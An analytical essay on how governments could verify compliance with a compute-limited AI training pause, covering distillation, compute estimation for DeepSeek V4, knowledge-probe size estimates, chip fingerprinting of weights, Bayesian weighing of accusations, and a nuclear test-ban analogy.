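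By late November, the Chinese developer Z.ai had missed its release date that month for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was also slowed and began distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

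However, the United States restricted access to computing at almost the same time. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and Moonshot had relied on such chips to develop Kimi K3. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, a foreign data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese customers with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Centres that already served such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

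The timing partly separates the two causes. The rule came into force when GLM-5.5 was already nearly due, so it can hardly be the main reason the model wasn't ready in November. Z.ai's sources connected the rule with a further delay, from the end of the year into 2027. Moonshot's widely quoted forecast, by contrast, assumes that the company loses all its computing abroad. It says the interval between major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more, but it doesn't measure how much Moonshot depends on copying.

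Other causes could have contributed. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing model behind Z.ai's stopgap release, GLM-5.4, and large models often run late. Tencent, which is not among the developers in Anthropic's report, also postponed its next model that month, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blamed the chip controls. Companies may also have begun adjusting before the rule applied to them. The restrictions also interact, since a developer that has collected millions of good answers still needs chips to train a model on them.

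The only estimate for distillation alone comes from researchers at DeepSeek. According to KIberblick, they thought in October that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Distillation would then be shortening the lag by 3–6 months. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, so this is a gain of 0.14 to 0.28 units, or a factor of about 2 to 5 in training compute with their value of k.

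This is a second-hand report of an internal guess, and it starts from a shorter lag than the eight months CAISI measured for V4. But DeepSeek's researchers are better placed than most to judge, and their estimate falls between the American claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development and the Chinese claim that there is nothing to discuss. If the estimate is about right, distillation could explain a model that seemed to need three times the permitted compute, but it would leave most of a hundredfold discrepancy unexplained.

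The delays can't confirm that figure yet, because they don't show how good GLM-5.5 would have been with unrestricted access to Claude. The next few months may be more informative, because Z.ai has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips while Moonshot depends on rented capacity. If Z.ai keeps falling behind even with enough chips, the safeguards will look like the more important cause.

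### Whether a distilled model can surpass its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. At best it ends up as good as the teacher, and it is usually somewhat worse. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University themselves warned that developers who rely heavily on distillation could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

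A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher on problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose the teacher solves each problem in a set half the time. If the developer collects four attempts at each problem and discards the wrong ones, it will have at least one correct solution for about 94% of the problems. A student trained on those solutions may then do better than the teacher does in a single attempt. The developer can also continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own successes and no longer needs the teacher's answers. Or it can combine teachers with different strengths. Anthropic describes Z.ai collecting solutions to hacking problems from another American company's model and using Claude mainly to grade them.

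Researchers disagree about how much distillation improves a model. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this doesn't show a substantial effect. Lambert argues that grading during reinforcement learning is too messy to give a large improvement, and that Chinese laboratories couldn't afford to use the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, as graders.

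Recent results fit the idea that student models can surpass a strong model in narrow, checkable subjects but not overall. In CAISI's tests, V4 beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but did much worse on held-out benchmarks, and on Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have stayed at least four months behind the leading American ones. If distillation readily produced models better than their teachers, at least one Chinese model should have taken the lead by now.

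But Chinese developers might have stayed behind for lack of chips even if distillation had no limit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A limit on distillation is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

An accuser's strongest evidence would be a model that clearly beat every model its developer could have accessed, on held-out tests in many subjects. Only accessible models count in this comparison because the strongest ones are often unavailable. For example, Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the public and has seen no attempts to distil it. Dates can also rule out a teacher model, since a model finished in March cannot have been trained on the outputs of one released in May.

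American companies' own records are a weaker check, because a developer can obtain training data from their models without contacting them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) explains that resellers give people in China access to American models and sell records of the conversations to AI developers. Distilling from an open-weight model leaves no central record at all. If Anthropic and OpenAI had found almost no suspicious traffic before a surprising release, the distillation defence would therefore look less convincing, though still possible. Uren expected the resale market to blunt any American countermeasures short of a ban, but the November reports suggest that the safeguards had more effect than Uren expected.

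Distillation would be an even weaker explanation for a rival's progress during a long pause. If American developers also stopped making stronger models, the models a rival could distill from would stop improving. Distillation could help the rival close the remaining gap once, but it could hardly explain steady progress after that.

### Further training of an existing model

A developer can also give more post-training to a model it already owns. DeepSeek reported in a peer-reviewed paper that reinforcement learning raised the score of its experimental R1-Zero model on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, and took less than 4% of the chip-hours needed to train V3.

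Such large gains are typical only of tasks with clear right answers. Reinforcement learning improves a model's use of the information it already has, but adds few new facts about, say, regional history or rare diseases. If a rival's new model had far more factual knowledge than its predecessor across many such subjects, post-training on mathematics and programming would be a poor explanation, and a new pre-training run would be more likely.

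A model's design can change between releases too. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and its developer, Z.ai, says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times. If the claim holds up in independent tests, an accuser that guessed the model's size from its performance would overestimate it by a factor of three or four.

A developer can start from someone else's model. Anyone who downloads V3 gets the benefit of a training run more than three times the Scher draft's limit without performing it. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can also be downloaded. The best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer with little compute can start close to the frontier and specialise from there.

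This defence is easier to check than a claim about distillation, because the developer has to name a particular published model. It fails if the new model is much larger than the published one or has a different internal structure, unless the developer can show how it converted one into the other. When the structures match, tests of a model's ancestry can sometimes show whether the new model was derived from the published one.

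### More computing per answer and better tools

Extra computing can improve a finished model's everyday answers as well as its benchmark scores. One method is to have the model attempt a problem many times and submit the most common answer. This works because correct attempts agree, while mistakes tend to differ. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of values, the correct answer will nearly always win the vote, given enough attempts. In the same paper, DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's competition score from 77.9% to 86.7% by voting, with no further training. Voting can't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, and it is harder to apply to tasks such as writing software, where two correct answers may look different.

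An evaluator can test whether extra computing at run time explains a rival's advantage by capping the number of tokens and attempts. If the advantage disappears under the cap, the extra computing was responsible. Otherwise, the model itself is better. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders may have to estimate the computing from its speed and price, and a company can hide the true cost by selling at a loss.

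A developer can also train a model on answers that took a lot of computing to produce, so that it later gives similar answers with less. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction of distillation for companies short of chips, because the result of one compute-heavy query can be reused. A model trained this way on its own best attempts would keep its advantage under the cap, which rules out heavy computing during the test but not beforehand.

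The software around a model can also raise its performance by letting it search the web, run programs, keep notes or divide a job among several copies of itself. These tools can help a lot on long tasks, where a model that can run its own code finds errors it would otherwise have missed. An accuser can check for this by running the rival's model and an older one in the same software. If the gap between them closes, the tools explain the surprising performance.

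The surrounding software may even send requests to someone else's model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some users of programming tools. A government that tested either service while it was forwarding requests could have measured an American model and accused a Chinese company of training it. CAISI's tests of V4 avoided this problem because CAISI ran the model itself.

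### Late release of an older model

A model released during a pause may predate it. Developers often use their strongest models internally before selling them. OpenAI, for example, released Astra about a month after publishing its proofs. Developers may wait longer if they are still testing a model, lack the chips to serve it to customers, or want to keep it for their own research.

Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP the month before the pause and released during it would look like a hundredfold violation, although its developer had broken no rule. A state that expected a pause would also have a reason to finish large training runs before it began and hold back the results.

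GLM-5.5 shows how small the difference between a lawful release and a breach could be. Suppose a pause with a limit below the model's training compute had begun on 1 January 2027, and Z.ai released the model in March. The release would be lawful if the company had finished training in December, as it originally hoped, but a breach if the shortage of chips had delayed the end of training until February, even though the model could perform identically in both cases.

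An accuser would therefore need evidence of when the training happened. A model must have had some training since the pause began if it learned from a teacher model released after that date, or if it can describe later events without looking them up. But a developer could add recent material to an old model with a small and possibly lawful amount of further training, so evidence of recent training would count against the defence only if it pointed to the large run itself.

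## What weights, outputs and technical reports reveal about training

Some evidence about a training run survives in the finished model. Open-weight models are the easiest to study, because outsiders can examine every parameter and often have a technical report to compare with the weights. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders have to work from its answers, speed and price.

### Counting the operations behind DeepSeek V4 Pro

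*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the successor to V3, covers two models. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek reports training Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion.

Anyone with the files can check the parameter counts. V4 Pro has 61 layers. Each contains 384 experts that receive only some of the tokens and one that receives all of them, and each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters:

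61 × 385 × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion

The rest of the model makes up the difference. Each token passes through seven experts per layer, which accounts for 28 billion of the 49 billion active parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the pre-training compute is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about three times V3's. (With the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek gives as a minimum for both models, it would be 9.4 × 10²⁴.)

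Outsiders cannot check the token count in the same way. Training changes the parameters' values but not their number, so the files would be the same size if DeepSeek had used 99 trillion tokens. According to teaching slides from the INK Lab at the University of Southern California, it is an open question whether anyone can infer from open weights how a developer trained a model. The lab suggests looking for signs of Muon, the method DeepSeek used to adjust most of V4's parameters, but says nobody has researched this yet. Even if it worked, it would identify the method but not the amount of training.

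Other documents are vaguer than DeepSeek's. NVIDIA offers V4 Pro to its own customers, and its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists the training data only as more than 10 trillion tokens.

| Training tokens | Where the number comes from | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | Nvidia's minimum | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek's report | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 34 trillion | Amount that would reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
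| 99 trillion | DeepSeek's figure, if understated threefold | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

V4 Pro exceeds the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP even with Nvidia's minimum, so the uncertainty would make no difference under that limit. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would comply even if DeepSeek had understated its data threefold. But the reported run is only 3% below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the case would then depend on a number that outsiders cannot check.

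A margin of 3% is also smaller than the error in the formula. C ≈ 6ND leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones. These take a larger share of the compute as texts get longer, and DeepSeek trained V4 on texts of up to a million tokens. The formula also leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to reproduce their skills. If post-training took 4% as much compute as pre-training, the total would pass 10²⁵.

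V4's performance would not reveal a threefold understatement of its training compute either. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, tripling the compute adds about 0.18 units, or roughly four months of progress by the best models. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the leading models and CAISI put it about eight months behind, so their estimates differ by two to five months. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 32 trillion tokens for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so DeepSeek's token count looks ordinary, but as with V3, this is only weak support for it.

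### Models that outsiders can only query

Outsiders don't even know a closed model's parameter count, but they can estimate it from the model's speed. The chips have to read all the active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a model with more active parameters runs more slowly on the same hardware. An outsider who guesses the hardware can work backwards from the speed to the number of active parameters. However, the speed also changes if the developer spreads the model over more chips, stores its parameters in a more compact format, or serves more customers at once. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more.

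Price is a poor guide to a model's size when chips are scarce. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes a footnote in which DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing limited its V4 Pro service. DeepSeek expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. Someone estimating the model's size from its price would then wrongly conclude that it had shrunk.

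Li's own method relies on obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened. A model cannot work these out the way it can work out a new sum, so it has to store them. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The number of obscure facts a model knows therefore puts a lower limit on its number of parameters.

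Bojie Li, who works at the company Pine AI and is not the co-author of that study, compiled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li put them to 93 open-weight models of known size and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

N is the total number of parameters, and each tenfold increase in it adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. An outsider can reverse the formula to estimate a closed model's size from its score. Li tested this by predicting the size of each open model from the other 92. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

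The range is wide partly because the score rises slowly with model size, so an error of five percentage points in the score doubles or halves the estimated size. In the first version of the paper, Li put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* re-examined. Replying as bojieli, Li listed results from other ways of scoring the same answers. Several of them put GPT-5.5 between 2.6 and 7.8 trillion parameters, and Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest".

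Refusals also distort size estimates. Li's method puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.6 at about 1.6 trillion, but Li doesn't believe that Anthropic's models shrank. The newer ones more often decline to answer when they are unsure, which lowers their scores, so Li treats such estimates as minimums.

For an accuser, the method has one clear advantage over estimates based on capability, which go out of date as software improves. Li found almost no change over time in the number of facts known by models of a given size. But in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4 Flash did slightly better than that of the earlier V3.2 on two benchmarks of factual knowledge, with less than half as many parameters. Presumably DeepSeek used more or better text, so a developer can get more facts into a smaller model.

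Even a perfect estimate of a model's size would leave its training compute uncertain. Knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones, while compute depends on active parameters and tokens. V4 Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, and V3 uses about 5.5%. If GPT-5.5 uses between 3% and 10%, and OpenAI trained it on 30 to 100 trillion tokens, Li's range for its size implies between 8 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For most compute thresholds within that range, the estimate could not settle a dispute between an accuser who cited the top and an accused rival who cited the bottom.

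### Dating a model by what it knows

An outsider can estimate when a developer last trained a model by switching off web search and asking the model about events whose dates are known. If the model can describe events from May, its training continued at least until May. A government could use this to check a company's claim that it finished a model before a pause.

The test can easily date a model's training too early, because people go on writing about an event for years. Li gives the example of Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly named 19 challenges from the 2023 contest, which had taken place more than a year earlier. Evaluators therefore need many questions about widely reported events, and should expect few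 correct answers about the last few months before a model's training ended.

Later updates make the result even less certain, because they take little compute. Adding 10 billion tokens of recent news to V4 Pro would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of its reported pre-training. The Scher draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow about 340 billion tokens. So a model that can describe last month's election may have received nearly all of its training years ago.

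Obscure facts would be more revealing. If a model answered questions about minor events from after the start of a pause as accurately as questions about minor events from before it, its developer had probably trained it on a great deal of recent text, which would be harder to explain as a small update. Failure to answer the later questions would prove little, since the developer may not have collected recent text.

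### Tests of ancestry and the Pangu dispute

A developer accused of a secret run may reply that it built its model on an existing one. Outsiders who have the weights of both models can test that claim by comparing them directly. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, so the weights of two independently trained models should not match parameter by parameter. Further training changes the numbers, but a 2024 study cited in the USC slides found that the overall direction of the weights changes little. A model built on another should therefore still resemble it.

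The comparison is harder when the developer has also changed the model's structure. This difficulty arose in a dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model Huawei released in mid-2025. The model has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and Huawei said it had trained it on its own Ascend chips. In early July an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed in a GitHub analysis that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

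Qwen2.5-14B is not a mixture of experts, so HonestAGI could not compare the two models parameter by parameter. It examined the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In each layer it measured the spread of the values in four grids of attention parameters, then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in each model. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.927, where 1 would mean they had the same shape. HonestAGI considered this far too high for independent models and concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model and trained it further.

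Within days, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code under licence. Pangu's developers also criticised the test, replying on GitHub that the same method gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 for pairs that included a model from Baichuan, another Chinese company.

That reply badly damages HonestAGI's argument. A high correlation is evidence of copying only if independent models rarely have one, and developers who use similar designs and training recipes may well end up with similar profiles. But the reply doesn't show that Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, because copying can't be ruled out by a test that can't detect it. An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had repackaged Qwen models, but the allegation rested on the writer's word.

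Huawei reported training Pangu Pro MoE on about 13 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a pause with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, Huawei's insistence that it had trained the model from scratch would have amounted to admitting a breach. HonestAGI's accusation that Huawei had built on an existing model would have offered Huawei a possible defence, since starting from an existing model may require much less training.

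For closed models, Li compares wrong answers. Two good models will agree on many correct answers whatever their origin, but independent models rarely invent the same wrong year for the same obscure museum. Li takes the rare-fact questions that both models answered wrongly and calculates the share on which they gave the same wrong answer:

| Pair of models | Same wrong answer | Li's interpretation |
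|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 56% | Same underlying weights |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 23% | Further training of a shared ancestor |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0% | Separate training |
| Typical pair from different companies | 0% | Separate training |

Li places the boundaries at 30% and 10%. The method gets some known cases right. For example, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer 89% of the time, and Anthropic describes 4.1 as a post-training update. But that result comes from only nine questions. Li also found a 38% match (8 of 21 answers) between GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, but doesn't think this rules out an innocent explanation. Among roughly 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, a few should match closely by chance.

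Distillation can also produce shared mistakes. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched four models from four other companies on 36–50% of wrong answers. Li suggests that Baidu trained it heavily on a mixture of other models' outputs. A close match therefore supports an innocent explanation, either further training or distillation, but does not always show which. A result near zero would be evidence against a developer's claim that it had only updated an old model, although Li notes that the test cannot distinguish a new run from large changes to an existing base.

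### The chips behind DeepSeek V4

In December 2025, four months before V4 came out, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* alleged that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. Blackwell is Nvidia's successor to Hopper, and the United States bars its export to China. The allegation came from unnamed sources. As Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised it, data centres in countries that could legally buy the chips installed them and passed an inspection by equipment companies, and smugglers then dismantled the hardware and shipped it to China. DeepSeek did not comment. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

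In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made the same accusation, in a story published by Deccan Herald. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a cluster at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, and had probably also distilled American models. The official would not say how the government knew this, but said the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips.

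That prediction made the accusation hard to disprove, because if outsiders found no traces of Blackwell in the model, the official could say that DeepSeek had removed them. An accuser in a dispute over a pause could say the same of a rival, and a government asked to act on such an accusation would have reason to demand the underlying intelligence.

DeepSeek released V4 on 23 April. For V3, it had disclosed the type and number of chips and the hours they ran. Its account of V4's pre-training gives the number of tokens and many technical settings, but not the chips or hours. According to the V4 report, DeepSeek used both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips to test software that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. The day after the release, Huawei confirmed that its Ascend clusters could run V4.

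None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips, since running a model is far less demanding than training one. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr had reported that an attempt to move DeepSeek's training software to Ascend helped delay V4. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia chips, and assumed they were old Hoppers. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), which surveyed disclosures as of May, noted that despite many reports of DeepSeek training on Ascend, the company had not disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports.

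The published weights contained better evidence. On 12 November, almost seven months after the release, Will DePue published a forensic analysis, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. Their layout depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of the numbers survive training. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced them.

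V4 Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4 Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four are Blackwell chips. V3 matched Hopper chips, which DeepSeek had disclosed using.

This test is much stronger than HonestAGI's because DePue calculated how close a match chance alone could produce. With so many combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations). Each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell had a best result of at least 49 sigma. The test also agreed with the developers' disclosures for all 24 models whose hardware was public. The only alternative to Blackwell that DePue identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which the United States also restricts. DePue ruled it out for V4 Flash and considered it very unlikely for V4 Pro.

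A match shows which kind of chip generated the starting numbers. As Unemployment Labs acknowledges, this supports the conclusion that Blackwells also did the training but doesn't prove it. A match also doesn't show where the chips were. Until the American rental rule of November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully use Blackwells in another country over the internet. China Money Network quotes the investor Stephen Wu: "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A match therefore makes the official's claim about Blackwells much more credible, but it doesn't support the claim about Inner Mongolia, on which the smuggling charge depends.

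Smuggling on the necessary scale was at least possible. *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a cluster of 2,500 Blackwells would draw about 5 megawatts, or a third of one percent of that.

Under a pause, a chip fingerprint could help to date a training run. A match with a type of chip released after the pause began would undermine a claim that the entire model predated the pause. The method can also reveal later additions. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights that match Hopper, but a small part of the model matches Blackwell. An accuser would therefore have to check that the match with the newer chip covered most of the model.

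The fingerprint cannot show how much compute was used. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months to train V4 Pro, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000. The estimate starts from the same formula and the same reported token count, so although it agrees with The Information's "several thousand", it cannot test whether DeepSeek told the truth about its data. If the true count was 99 trillion, DeepSeek would have needed about three times as many chips or three times as long. At the speed implied by the estimate, 3,000 Blackwells could have performed 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in about five and a half months, and the weights would show the same match.

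## How much a release should count as evidence of a breach

Even after a government has measured a rival's model, estimated its training compute and looked for traces of the training run, it will usually be unable to rule out a lawful explanation. It then has to decide how suspicious to be and how to respond.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

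odds after the release = odds before the release × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the release if the rival cheated, divided by its probability if the rival complied. If the release is equally probable in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the release is not evidence either way, however impressive the model is.

The numbers in the following illustration are invented, except for the chances of lawful efficiency gains, which come from the forecasts of software progress discussed earlier. Before the release, a government sees a 5% probability that its rival has carried out a secret run, which is odds of 1 to 19. It thinks a rival that had done so would release a model this strong half the time. The model appeared a year after a reference model of equal capability, and its developer would have needed a hundredfold gain in efficiency to stay within the threshold. On Ho's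 forecast, a lawful developer had about a 3.4% chance of such a gain:

(1 / 19) × (0.50 / 0.034) ≈ 0.77

Odds of 0.77 to 1 are a probability of about 44%. On Scher's forecast, the chance of a hundredfold gain was 18.5%:

(1 / 19) × (0.50 / 0.185) ≈ 0.14

That is a probability of about 12%.

Even on Ho's forecast, a rival that releases such a model is more likely to have complied than cheated. Out of 1,000 rivals like this one, 50 would cheat, and 25 of those would release such a model. The other 950 would comply, and about 32 of them would release one.

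The government needs to know the chance that a complying rival would release such a model by any lawful means, and the efficiency forecasts are only a proxy for that chance. Distillation and late releases of older models raise it. It is lower if the company failed to find an available efficiency gain.

The accuser also has to say in advance what would count as a surprise. If it watches five fields, such as mathematics, programming and hacking, and would accuse the rival over an extraordinary result in any of them, it has five chances to be wrong. If a complying rival has a 3.4% chance of producing such a result in each field, independently of the others, it would be accused about 16% of the time.

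The starting probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, illustrates this with a treaty that requires each party to stay on its own side of a frozen river. One party finds marks on the ice. The marks probably have some other cause if the ice is thin, the water deep and the far bank worthless, but someone may well have crossed if the ice is thick and there is something valuable on the other side. Under an AI pause, suspicion should start higher if a rival could exceed the threshold with a few hundred chips that nobody is likely to find, and would gain something worth the risk.

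### How the disputed rate of progress decides the verdict

The table gives the probability that the rival cheated, given the release, for different starting probabilities. The figures are still based on the assumption that a cheating rival would release the model half the time.

| Probability of cheating before the release | Lawful chance 3.4% (Ho's forecast) | Lawful chance 11% (average of the two forecasts) | Lawful chance 18.5% (Scher's forecast) | Lawful chance 50% (Ho's forecast, reference model two years old) |
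|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 79% | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 94% | 82% | 73% | 50% |

Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to published forecasts and get very different probabilities of cheating. A commentator who starts at 20% and uses the forecast in Ho gets 79%, while a defender of the rival who starts at 1% and uses the forecast in Scher gets 3%.

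People who distrust the rival are likely to count their suspicion twice. They will start from a higher probability of a breach, which is legitimate, but they will also tend to prefer the forecast that makes the rival look guilty. They may also give weight to claims whose likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, DeepSeek's critics might well have claimed that it had 50,000 H100s whether or not it was hiding anything.

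An official who found the two forecasts equally credible before the release should average their chances of a lawful gain. The average is 11%, which implies a 19% probability of cheating. Averaging the two probabilities of cheating, 44% and 12%, would give 28%, which is too high because it ignores that the release is itself evidence of fast software progress. A lawful developer was more than five times as likely to manage the release on Scher's forecast as on Ho's, so the official should now give Scher's forecast more weight.

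The parties could reduce the dispute by agreeing, when they sign, on a rate and how to revise it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have records of lawful runs. After a year or two, those records would show how much capability developers were getting from a known amount of compute, at least below the limit. A threshold without monitoring would produce no such records.

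### Why a careful cheat might stay silent

In the example, a cheat shows its model publicly half the time, but a careful cheat has good reasons not to. A government that broke the pause for a military or intelligence advantage could use the model without releasing it, and a developer could use it privately to speed up its own research. Neither gains anything by giving the other side a model to test, and releasing the weights might also reveal which chips it was trained on.

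If a cheating rival would release such a model only 5% of the time, the release raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 7% under Ho's forecast. Under Scher's forecast, the release is evidence of compliance and lowers the probability to 1.4%, because a complying rival was nearly four times as likely as a cheating one to release the model. A developer that knows it stayed within the limit has less reason to withhold a model, since it has less to fear from scrutiny.

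The absence of a surprising model is only weak evidence that a rival is complying. If cheats release such a model half the time, a year without one should lower a 5% suspicion of cheating to about 2.7%. If they release one 5% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to 4.9%. A government that feels reassured because its rival releases only ordinary products is assuming that a cheat would release its more capable models.

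A rival that broke the pause could also make its model look less suspicious by delaying the release. A lawful explanation becomes more plausible as the reference model ages, so the rival could sell a model it had held back for a year as an unremarkable product. It would lose a year's revenue but could use the model privately in the meantime.

A cheat also has reasons to release its model at once. A large training run is expensive, and a company that has paid for one needs customers. A government may want the prestige of having the world's best model. It may also want to deter its rival, which only works if the rival knows about the capability, but a private demonstration to the other government could achieve that without giving outsiders anything to examine. And in a large organisation, the people who launch a product may not know that the training run behind it broke the limit.

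These motives apply more to companies than to secret state programmes, so a release should shift suspicion from the state towards companies. Suppose the government's 5% suspicion consists of a 1% chance that a company has cheated for profit and a 4% chance that the state has a secret programme. Suppose also that the company would release its model 80% of the time and the state 2% of the time. On Ho's forecast, the release raises the probability of a cheating company from 1% to about 19% and lowers the probability of a secret state programme from 4% to 2%, so searching military sites would be the wrong response.

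### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The American and Soviet governments argued for more than a decade over a similar inference. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the yield of each Soviet test from its seismic waves:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + correction for geology

Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the United States had derived A and B from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while colder rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well, so the same explosion looks larger there. In 1977 an American panel adopted a correction about half as large as the data suggested, so that it would be unlikely to underestimate Soviet tests. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions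 at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) puts B at 0.79 and the full difference between the sites at roughly 0.4 units of magnitude. Correcting for only half of that difference would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 270 kilotons.

From 1981 to 1990, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had used the correction to seismic yield estimates to classify tests that appeared to be around 300 kilotons as compliant. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit. About as many American tests also appeared to exceed it when measured by the same methods.

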